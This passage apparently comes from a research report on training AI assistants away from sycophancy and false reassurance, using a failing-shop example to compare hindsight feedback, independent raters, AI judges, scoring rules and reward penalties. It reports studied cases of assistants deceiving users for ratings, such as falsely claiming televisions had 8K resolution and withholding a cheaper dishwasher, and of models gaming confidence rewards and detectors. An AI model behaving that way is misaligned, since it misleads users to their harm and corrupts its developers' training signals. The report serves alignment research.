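How much the missing step would add depends on how developers build each new version. As an example with invented numbers, suppose these owners all have failing shops and, before they ask anything, 40% wrongly expect to recover. False reassurance convinces half of the others who receive it. Owners who expect recovery prefer the reassuring answer to an accurate one 80% of the time, and the others prefer it 45% of the time. The first assistant gives the reassuring answer 20% of the time. Each round of training uses the owners' latest preferences at $\beta = 1$.

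| | Share of reassuring answers after four rounds, if reassurance changes nobody's mind | The same, if it convinces half of the doubters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each version starts from the original model | 26% | 29% |
| Each version starts from the previous one | 52% | 67% |

If the developer starts from the original model each time, the loop settles almost immediately and changed beliefs add only three percentage points. They add fifteen if each version builds on the last, but most of the increase still comes from training repeatedly on a preference that owners already had. An assistant could therefore become much more reassuring without changing any beliefs, so evidence that assistants are getting more reassuring wouldn't show that this loop is the cause.

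An experiment could test fairly directly whether repeated reassurance changes people's beliefs in ways that make them prefer reassuring answers. Researchers would randomly assign people to a reassuring or an accurate assistant for a few weeks and record their beliefs before and after. All participants would then compare the same new pairs of answers, some about the question they had discussed and some about other people's problems, without knowing which assistant wrote them. If the reassured group favoured reassurance more strongly than the other group only on their own question, changed beliefs would be the likely reason. If they favoured it more on every question, they had probably got used to being comforted. Training a separate reward model on each group's choices would show whether the difference is large enough to affect the next assistant.

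## Feedback given later or by someone else

When a shop owner rates a hopeful forecast for her business in January, nobody knows yet whether it is right, and she badly wants it to be. Developers can change either condition and still rely on human judgement. They can ask her to rate the forecast again in the summer, ask her beforehand what kind of answers she wants, or have someone who doesn't own the shop do the rating. They can also give the job to another AI model.

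### Waiting for the outcome

Anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict where it will lead, and the advice itself affects the prediction. Suppose the owner will borrow against her house if the assistant forecasts recovery, but not if it forecasts failure. The loan is worth 10 to her if the shop recovers and costs her 20 if it fails, and not borrowing is worth 0. If the hopeful forecast leaves her believing that recovery has probability $b$, the loan seems to be worth

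$$10b - 20(1-b).$$

At $b = 80\%$ this is 4, so the hopeful forecast looks better than the bleak one. But if the true chance of recovery is 20%, the loan is worth −14. A more hopeful answer raises $b$ without changing the true chance, so training on immediate ratings rewards the assistant for raising her expectations.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, designed a training method to remove this incentive. It would be wrong to let people take out ruinous loans just to collect better ratings, so the method simulates the consequences:

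1. The assistant talks to a real or simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. Developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so a persuasive answer can't make the outcome look better.
4. An evaluator, either a person or a model, learns the outcome and then judges the conversation.
5. Those judgements train the assistant in the usual way.

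The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. In the loan example, the hopeful forecast loses as long as the simulator's estimate of the chance of recovery is below two in three.

It does have to run for long enough, because a loan feels like a relief in the month it pays the rent. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two answers by at most

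$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each month is worth between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 8.1 after one month, 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years.

### Results with shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer chooses between three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant has the list of features. The customer scores −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. If the product meets it, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B,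 a large model from Meta, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged the assistants.

The customer hopes that a cheap television has 8K resolution but doesn't claim that it does. An assistant that falsely says yes is therefore reassuring the customer rather than agreeing with a stated belief.

A small model trained on immediate judgements learned to do this. In one conversation it said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. When the judge gave feedback only after learning whether each purchase met the requirement, the resulting assistant's customers had an average score of 0.18. The average was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate.

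The researchers then had 200 people each do one shopping task with an assistant trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Until people found out what they had bought, they liked the honest assistant almost as much as the other one. In the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, by contrast, people rated the accurate assistant lower. But the television buyers had never seen the sets before and weren't spending their own money, so they had much less reason to resent bad news than an owner hearing about her shop.

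Training with hindsight had less effect on the model's tendency to agree with users. On a benchmark of how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. It scored 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The training covered only shopping, so these scores don't show how well the method would work if developers applied it to sycophancy directly.

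The method also has a weakness in the shop. The evaluator in this version learns only about the product the customer bought, and can miss false claims about the others. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on sale had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant named the $950 one and said that no other met the requirement. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so nothing seemed wrong. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the assistant's claim was also false. In another version the evaluator gets the full facts, and would learn that the $770 dishwasher had adjustable racks too.

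An owner who closes her shop after a bleak forecast is in the same position as that customer, because she will never learn whether the shop would have recovered. If she stays open after a hopeful forecast, she will find out. Later ratings from real owners would therefore correct overly hopeful forecasts more often than overly bleak ones, and an assistant trained on those ratings might become too quick to tell people to close. Simulation has an advantage over waiting here because it can run both choices.

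### From a failed shop to a low rating

Outside a simulation, hindsight feedback requires the facts to come out, the owner to connect them to the assistant's answer, and the developer to collect the owner's new rating. Some corrections are lost at each step.

Suppose an assistant falsely assures 100 owners of failing shops that business will improve, and 30 of them press thumbs-up immediately. By the summer, 90 of the shops have failed and ten are struggling but still open. Of the 90 owners, 36 think the forecast was partly to blame, while the others blame the weather or a new supermarket. The developer asks the 36 to rate the old answer and a quarter reply, so it now has nine low ratings and 30 high ones. If all 36 had replied, there would be 36 low ratings. If all 90 had blamed the forecast and a quarter had replied, there would be about 22. In this example, getting more replies would help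 most. That may be difficult, because an owner whose shop has closed has little reason to open the app she used to run it.

The owner's wishes can also distort her later judgement. She may blame the weather because she doesn't want to think she was foolish, or blame the assistant for a loan she would have taken anyway. Luck can make an accurate forecast look wrong too, since about one in five shops with a 20% chance of recovery will recover. Averaging feedback from many owners evens out the luck, but it doesn't correct a shared habit of blaming the wrong thing.

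A simulation meets all three requirements, because the evaluator receives the outcome together with the conversation and has to give a judgement. But someone must be able to predict the outcome. This was possible in the shopping experiments because the features were in a table, but there is no such table for predicting next spring's trade.

Hindsight feedback should also correct regretted actions better than false beliefs that nobody disproves. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude got low ratings when users had acted in ways they regretted, but above-average ratings when users had adopted a false belief. Users who regret an action have already reconsidered it, but they may never find out that a belief is false. If an assistant tells the owner that her former business partner turned customers against her, nothing that happens by the summer is likely to show whether that's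 true. She could rate the answer again every year and still be grateful for it. Simulation wouldn't help much either, because the simulation would have to rely on a guess about what the partner did. Hindsight feedback is therefore better suited to forecasts that can be checked by a known date.

More recent research addresses parts of this problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. After a task succeeds, a model estimates which steps contributed. This helps connect an outcome with its causes, but the outcome is success at a task, not a person's later opinion of some advice. Anderson and colleagues propose rewarding assistants for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. Measuring these would require following up with users after their conversations.

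### Asking people in advance

A developer can also ask users what kind of answers they want before they have any to rate. In September, the owner doesn't know whether her next forecast will be good or bad. An assistant that predicts recovery regardless of her accounts would be useless to her, so she has good reason to ask for the truth. In January, she has two answers in front of her and may prefer the one with good news.

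In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Coelho and Hale analysed the standing instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and some people wanted the truth even if "it hurts". A mixture of helpfulness and friendliness came next, at 23%.

The other 51% may also have wanted the truth. The instructions averaged 40 words, and people may leave out what they take for granted. Two people who independently classified the same instructions agreed only moderately. Most of those who asked for truthfulness wanted facts or accuracy, which covers the shop's accounts but not its future. Others asked the AI to admit when it was uncertain, which is more useful to the owner because an honest forecast for her shop is a probability.

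Surveys like this probably underestimate the demand for comforting beliefs. If the owner tells an assistant to always forecast recovery, its forecast won't comfort her much, because she knows why she is getting it. False reassurance works best on someone who hasn't asked for it, so people could want comfort quite strongly and almost never put it in their instructions.

A few respondents did knowingly ask for an illusion. One wrote that although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way". But that illusion is about the assistant's feelings. A person can enjoy it while knowing it is false, as she might enjoy a film, and it wouldn't lead her to take out a loan.

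People who want the truth may also fail to recognise it. Coelho and Hale looked at 50 of the respondents' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Coelho and Hale note that users weren't always aware of the errors, so these choices aren't evidence that anyone preferred a falsehood.

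Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose the assistant's role in advance. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. The assistant has to justify its disagreements, and the user can overrule it. The owner might choose the coach in September, then switch to the concierge in January as soon as the coach predicts failure. A developer could delay the switch until the next morning, which would still leave the decision to the owner. The developer could also use her September choice in training by asking raters whether an answer did what she had asked for, not whether she liked it.

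### Choosing not to know

Some people would decline to hear the truth even if asked in advance, as most people at risk of Huntington's disease declined the genetic test. An assistant has several ways to respect that wish without saying anything false, for example when the owner wants help with her lease but no forecast.

| What the assistant does | What the owner is likely to believe afterwards |
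| --- | --- |
| Forecasts failure | The shop will probably fail |
| Says that it is leaving out the forecast, as she asked | Whatever she believed before, and she knows she can still ask |
| Mentions only the encouraging figures | The shop is doing better than it is |
| Forecasts recovery | The shop will probably recover |

Only the second gives her what she asked for. Her uncertainty is still accurate, and she can change her mind before she signs anything. A false forecast takes away her reason to ask again. Mentioning only the encouraging figures can mislead her almost as badly, even if they are all true, because she will assume they are typical.

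Openly leaving out the forecast works only if the assistant treats all owners alike. If it asks "Are you sure you want to know?" only when the accounts are bad, the owner can infer from the question that the forecast is bad. It should ask every owner, before it sees the accounts.

The assistant also can't answer some questions usefully without revealing the forecast, such as whether she should borrow against her house. It can tell her this and let her decide whether she still wants the advice, but it shouldn't recommend the loan to protect her from the news.

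### Raters with nothing at stake

An independent rater has no stake in the shop and is probably less likely to hold the owner's mistaken beliefs, but she may still pick the kinder answer out of sympathy.

A rater may also hold misconceptions that most people share, such as the idea that a busy December means a healthy business. Hiring more raters cancels out random mistakes, but it makes the majority more likely to repeat a common one. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer because of a common misconception, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 98% of the time.

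Experts help catch misconceptions. An accountant would see at once that a supplier who suddenly wants cash up front has lost confidence in the business. But she can still be too kind, and she can't judge the forecast properly without the accounts.

A developer could have different raters judge accuracy and kindness. One rater would see the accounts and the forecast, but not the owner's message, and judge only whether the forecast fits the figures. Another would read the message and judge whether the answer treated the owner considerately. If the figures were bad, a bleak forecast in kind words would score well with both raters, while a hopeful one would lose marks with the first however warm it was. This wouldn't work for every question, because the owner's message may be the only evidence if, for example, she asks what her former partner was thinking.

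Models can also stand in for outside raters. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a model to simulate the perspectives of several relevant people and builds training comparisons from those perspectives. For the shop, these people might be the landlord, the supplier and the owner's husband. Across four models, the method reduced the assistants' endorsement rate by an average of 89% when users said they intended to cause harm. On general requests for advice, the gap between the assistants' endorsement rate and the human rate fell from 17.8% to 8.0%.

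These are large improvements in how often assistants endorse users, but an assistant can match the human rate and still endorse the wrong people. All the perspectives also come from one model, so if it predicts that the shop will recover, the landlord it simulates may expect the same.

### AI judges and written principles

AI judges are cheaper than experts and, unlike a shop owner, have no stake in the answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, which a language model uses to criticise and revise answers and to choose the better of two. Those choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do it in writing, before any owner asks for good news.

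Developers now also train models using longer documents, such as specifications and constitutions. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes data generated from these documents, and they cite OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

A judge that applied the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy literally could miss reassurance that contradicts what a frightened owner expects. To cover her case, a principle would have to forbid making the outlook sound better than the evidence supports, whether or not the user has said what she expects.

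Even a well-worded principle isn't enough if the judge doesn't have the facts. In the shopping experiments, the judge was also a model, and its satisfaction scale reserved the top mark for clear, accurate and very helpful information and the bottom mark for misleading or incorrect information. The judge still gave mostly top marks to the assistant whose customers averaged −0.71. It was playing a customer and couldn't see the features, so a confident false answer looked the same as an accurate one. Nothing suggests that its ratings reflected a preference for comfort. Some of the demand for reassurance that developers find in ratings may likewise come from raters who can't tell which answer is true.

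A judge can also pick up a bias from its own training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. It found that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to continue text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from example answers. A developer who uses a judge that has never learned from human comparisons might therefore still get one that favours agreement, though this is an inference, because the study is about assistants.

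The finding also conflicts with the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy often increases after preference training. Their claim and the finding can both be true, since preference training can amplify a tendency that the starting model already has. We also can't learn from the open models what happens when a company adds its own users' thumbs-up ratings.

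Developers can check a judge fairly easily with the same kind of matched test that would distinguish reassurance from agreement in an assistant. They would show the judge a hopeful and a bleak forecast for the same failing shop twice, changing only whether the owner wants to keep the shop. A judge asked only about accuracy should choose the same forecast both times. If it chooses the hopeful one only when the owner wants to keep the shop, it has the bias that developers brought it in to remove.

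## Rewarding accuracy and penalising agreement

Even an impartial judge has to pick the better of two answers before anyone knows how the shop will do. A developer with records of how earlier shops did can score the assistant's forecasts against those results instead of using a judge. If no outcome will settle the question, the developer can keep the reward learned from human preferences and reduce it when an answer endorses a user's mistake.

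### Scoring forecasts

Suppose the assistant has to state the shop's chance of recovery as a number, $q$. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, charges it the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome, with recovery counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the one before it is zero only when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score proper if the true probability is the best forecast, as it is here. When the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected loss of 0.16 and a forecast of 70% has one of 0.41. The formula doesn't include the owner's relief at hearing 70%, so that relief can't improve the assistant's score.

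A simple reward for being right is less useful. An assistant that earned 1 for each correct prediction would do best to predict failure for every shop with less than an even chance, and would have no reason to tell an owner at 45% anything different from an owner at 5%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewards of this kind often make a model's stated confidence less reliable, because they don't penalise guessing. Its alternative has the model give an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is correct, and pays

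$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct, stated with honest confidence, earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. The model therefore does best to give the likeliest answer and to be honest about how likely it is. "It will fail", at 80%, earns 0.64, while "it will recover", at 20%, earns 0.04.

The proof works for any proper score whose loss is bounded. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded, and it fails in the same formula. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would favour the absurd one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards, and that accuracy suffers most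 on harder questions.

Even a good scoring rule barely penalises mild reassurance. Saying 30% instead of 20% raises the expected loss only from 0.16 to 0.17. Suppose the developer also rewards users' ratings, which add $kq$ to the reward because owners like higher numbers. The forecast that maximises the reward is then $p + k/2$, so with $k = 0.2$ the assistant tells the owner 30%. Brunnermeier and Parker found the same first-order gain and second-order cost in people, with the owner's well-being in place of the assistant's reward.

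The score also applies only to the number. An assistant could say 20% and then write three paragraphs about loyal customers, and the owner might end up believing 50%.

### Questions with no outcome

If the owner asks whether she was a good mother during her years in the shop, no later event will settle the question. A developer could check some of the facts, such as how often she was home for dinner, but not how much they should count. Scoring the answer against her children's opinion would make training depend on human ratings again, including any bias from what the children want to believe.

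The available evidence gives little reason to hope that training a model to be accurate on checkable questions would also make it franker about personal ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested two small open models before and after a final stage of training that rewarded answers a program could verify.

| Measure of sycophancy | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
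| Validation, indirectness and accepted framing (ELEPHANT) | 87.9%, 86.8% | 73.7%, 74.0% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions | 81.8%, 93.5% | 92.0%, 93.5% |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 63.8%, 67.9% | 45.1%, 45.7% |

The extra training barely affected the answers to personal questions, and OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions much more often afterwards. But this stage didn't train the models to forecast uncertain events or state their confidence, and training that did might carry over better.

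Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried a reward that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest answers from people when nobody can check them. The model answers the same question many times, and each time also predicts how all the answers will split. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted.

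Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. If 60% of the answers call it false, but the average prediction was that 45% would, then "false" scores $\ln(0.60/0.45)$, or about 0.29, and "true" scores $\ln(0.40/0.55)$, or about −0.32. Each response also scores higher if its prediction is accurate.

On true/false questions, this training made the model change its answer under pressure less often (4% of the time, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It worked about as well as two methods that train on correct answers, but needed much more computing. A variant without predictions also worked, so Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more.

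In principle, a developer could also use such a reward for questions about parenting. However, it favours answers that match the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a model has learned from its training text that struggling shops usually recover, its answers will consistently reflect that belief, and the reward will not discourage them.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

For questions where people's ratings are still the main signal, Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward. They require that, after training, the assistant endorse a user's false stance no more often than the starting model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so that the assistant keeps as much as possible of what it learned.

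Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false stance and 0 if it doesn't. The policy they want turns out to be the one that ordinary training produces when the reward is

$$r - \lambda A$$

instead of $r$. To find $\lambda$, consider the odds of an endorsing answer. As in the earlier calculation of how training amplifies a bias, ordinary training multiplies these odds by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two effects cancel when

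$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If this is negative, training was already making endorsement rarer and the penalty is zero.

For an owner who wrongly expects her failing shop to recover, every reassuring answer had a reward 0.405 higher than every accurate one. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is therefore $e^{0.405\beta}$, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.405 at any optimisation pressure. This penalty returns the probability of reassurance to its original 20%, from the 65.5% it would otherwise have reached at $\beta = 5$.

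The right penalty usually depends on the pressure $\beta$, because rewards vary within each group. In the example where one accurate answer in a hundred was outstanding, the right penalty is about 0.23 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 2$.

The penalty does not change the relative odds of responses within each group, so if training made a clear bleak forecast more common than a muddled one, it still does. Computing a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. That keeps endorsement constant only on average, so some users may hear more false agreement than before while others hear less.

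A more serious limit is that the starting model may already be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that its models' sycophancy scores before any preference training were at least 92% of their scores afterwards, so stopping the increase would have changed little. To cut the shop's 20% to 10% at $\beta = 1$, a developer would have to raise the penalty by another 0.81.

### Penalties in practice

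Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activity as input, to recognise sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 drafts.

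The test used 300 poems. The user said she really liked a poem, said she really disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which version of the feedback was most positive. Selecting drafts with the original reward model made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, and selecting with the corrected reward made it depend less. This showed that a penalty could work for choosing between drafts. Training is a harder test, because the assistant can learn what the probe fails to detect.

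Recent work casts doubt on penalties that act on one answer at a time. Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). In their data, a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a tiny one wrote most of the rejected answers. Training on these pairs made OLMo 3 considerably more sycophantic. Yet a judging model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

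This apparently happened because the large model was much more sycophantic in general and the assistant learned from the overall difference between the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a developer could throw away over 70% of such a dataset without making the resulting model less sycophantic.

Fel and colleagues found that removing suspicious pairs or penalising individual answers did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. The most effective method was to find the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then penalise the model for relying on that direction when preferring one answer to another. This kept sycophancy at its level before DPO and preserved nearly all the model's gains on other tests.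 The method worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

This doesn't refute the correction to the reward, because in DPO the assistant learns from answers that other models wrote, and if almost none of them endorse a mistake, a penalty has little effect. In reinforcement learning the assistant writes its own answers and is penalised whenever one endorses the user's mistake. But the penalty still depends on detecting the endorsement. Shapira and colleagues point out that people often imply their views rather than state them, that soft endorsement can look like neutrality, and that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

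### The correct fear that the penalty misses

The penalty applies only when an assistant agrees with a false stance, so it doesn't stop the assistant from talking an owner out of a correct fear. The poem test, like other tests that insert an opinion, can't detect an assistant that reassures everyone.

Penalising all agreement, true or false, would make things worse for an owner whose fear is correct. In an earlier example, an answer earned 0.30 more reward for agreeing with the owner and 0.10 more for telling her what she hoped to hear. For a hopeful owner, a penalty of 0.30 on all agreement lowers the reward advantage of false reassurance over the truth from 0.40 to 0.10. For the frightened owner, the truthful answer is the one that agrees with her, so the penalty raises that advantage from −0.20 to 0.10, and training that had made false reassurance rarer starts to make it more common.

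A penalty on unwarranted reassurance would have to compare the answer with the evidence. One version is

$$\kappa \max\big(0,\; \hat q - \hat p - m\big),$$

where $\hat q$ is the chance of recovery that a reader would infer from the answer, $\hat p$ is the chance that the accounts support, $m$ is a margin for honest disagreement, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Suppose an answer leaves readers thinking the shop has a 70% chance, when the accounts support 20%. With a margin of 10 points and $\kappa = 1$, the penalty is 0.40, almost exactly the size of the original reward gap. It is the same whether the owner wrote that she would be fine or that she was finished.

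The detector has to estimate both chances. To estimate $\hat q$, a developer could show several readers only the answer and ask what they now expect. This would catch an answer that never gives a number, such as one that says every shop has slow years. Estimating $\hat p$ is harder, and the developer would probably need a forecasting model trained with a proper score on data from past shops. If that model's estimate is too optimistic, at 50%, the penalty falls to 0.10 and most of the incentive to reassure remains.

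A model could also avoid this penalty by forecasting failure for everyone, so the developer should penalise unwarranted pessimism too, by using the distance between $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ in either direction. The detector can then work without information about what the owner hopes for, which people often don't say. The resulting penalty is close to a forecast score, applied to the impression the whole answer gives.

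*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader from Meta that already does part of this job. The grader first judges whether a user's claim is, for example, valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags only replies that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and it matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples.

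The grader wouldn't flag talking the frightened owner out of her fear as inappropriate agreement. It has a separate category, inappropriate pushback, for strong challenges to valid claims. A developer could start by searching that category for responses that make the outlook sound better than it is.

### Assistants that stop listening

An assistant can also lower its sycophancy score by ignoring what the user says. Suppose the owner responds to a bleak forecast by saying that her landlord has halved the rent. The assistant ought to raise its estimate, but one trained to stand firm may treat the news as pleading. Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by telling the model that its answer was wrong and counting how often it changed the answer, so a model that never did would appear to have no sycophancy.

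*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how models change their answers under pressure separately from how they change them in response to evidence. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note containing relevant evidence. The researchers then used DPO to train four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure.

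On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often after this training. It also became much worse at correcting its mistakes when shown evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference and 48.9 when the user presented it as her own view. But on questions about obscure people and things, the same training made the model both more resistant to pressure and somewhat better at using evidence.

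Training on both skills at once helped, but the two still didn't improve together in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same model components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

An earlier test also found that models trained to resist users often reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user hesitantly suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which focuses on how they reason about what the user has said, accepted 64.8–79.6%.

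Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a model allowed to do this can correct itself when challenged, even if the challenge contains no new information. Adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic can suppress this self-correction, and the size of the effect depends on how long the model's reply is allowed to be.

The choice of training examples also matters. In an experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. None of the examples showed the model when to disagree, and it went on to confirm wrong answers too.

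*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data in which each trivia question appears with one user who suggests a wrong answer and another who suggests the right one. The preferred reply corrects the first user and agrees with the second, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree with everyone.

The shop needs more than two cases. If every mistaken owner in the data is too hopeful, an assistant can score well by being pessimistic. The data also need to include owners who are wrongly afraid and owners whose hopes or fears are correct.

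### Keeping the warmth

Some proposed penalties would make an assistant colder without making it more truthful. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests measuring how closely the emotion in an answer matches the emotion in the user's message, and reducing the answer's reward by 0.1 times the amount by which the similarity exceeds 0.3. If a frightened business owner gets a bleak forecast in sympathetic words, with a similarity of 0.8, the answer loses 0.05. A breezy promise that trade will pick up would lose nothing, because its emotion doesn't match hers.

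Rewarding warmth carries risks, but they look manageable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small model with a judge whose scoring instructions emphasised these values. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played the same values down. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The 2.95-point difference is small, given that the researchers had looked for the worst cases.

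Naveed and Fain changed only a model's instructions, telling it to put accuracy first. On ELEPHANT's tests, it accepted users' framing in 20% of its answers, compared with 50% for the ordinary version, and it scored about the same on a general knowledge test. Its answers were still somewhat sympathetic, with half of them validating users, but people rated it lower than the ordinary version.

There is some reason to think people would accept the same forecast if it were worded more kindly. In the three-week experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, feeling understood explained more of the sycophantic assistant's appeal than finding the conversations helpful or feeling good afterwards did. But an owner who wants good news will still be disappointed by an unfavourable forecast, however kindly the assistant words it.

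A developer could build the distinction between kindness and false comfort into the training data by writing two versions of a kindly worded answer that differ only in their forecast. If the answer were about a shop's prospects, the bleak version would be preferred when the shop was failing and the hopeful version when it was sound. Other pairs would keep the forecast the same and prefer kind wording to curt wording. Every version could acknowledge that the year has been miserable, but could call the customers loyal only if the accounts showed them coming back.
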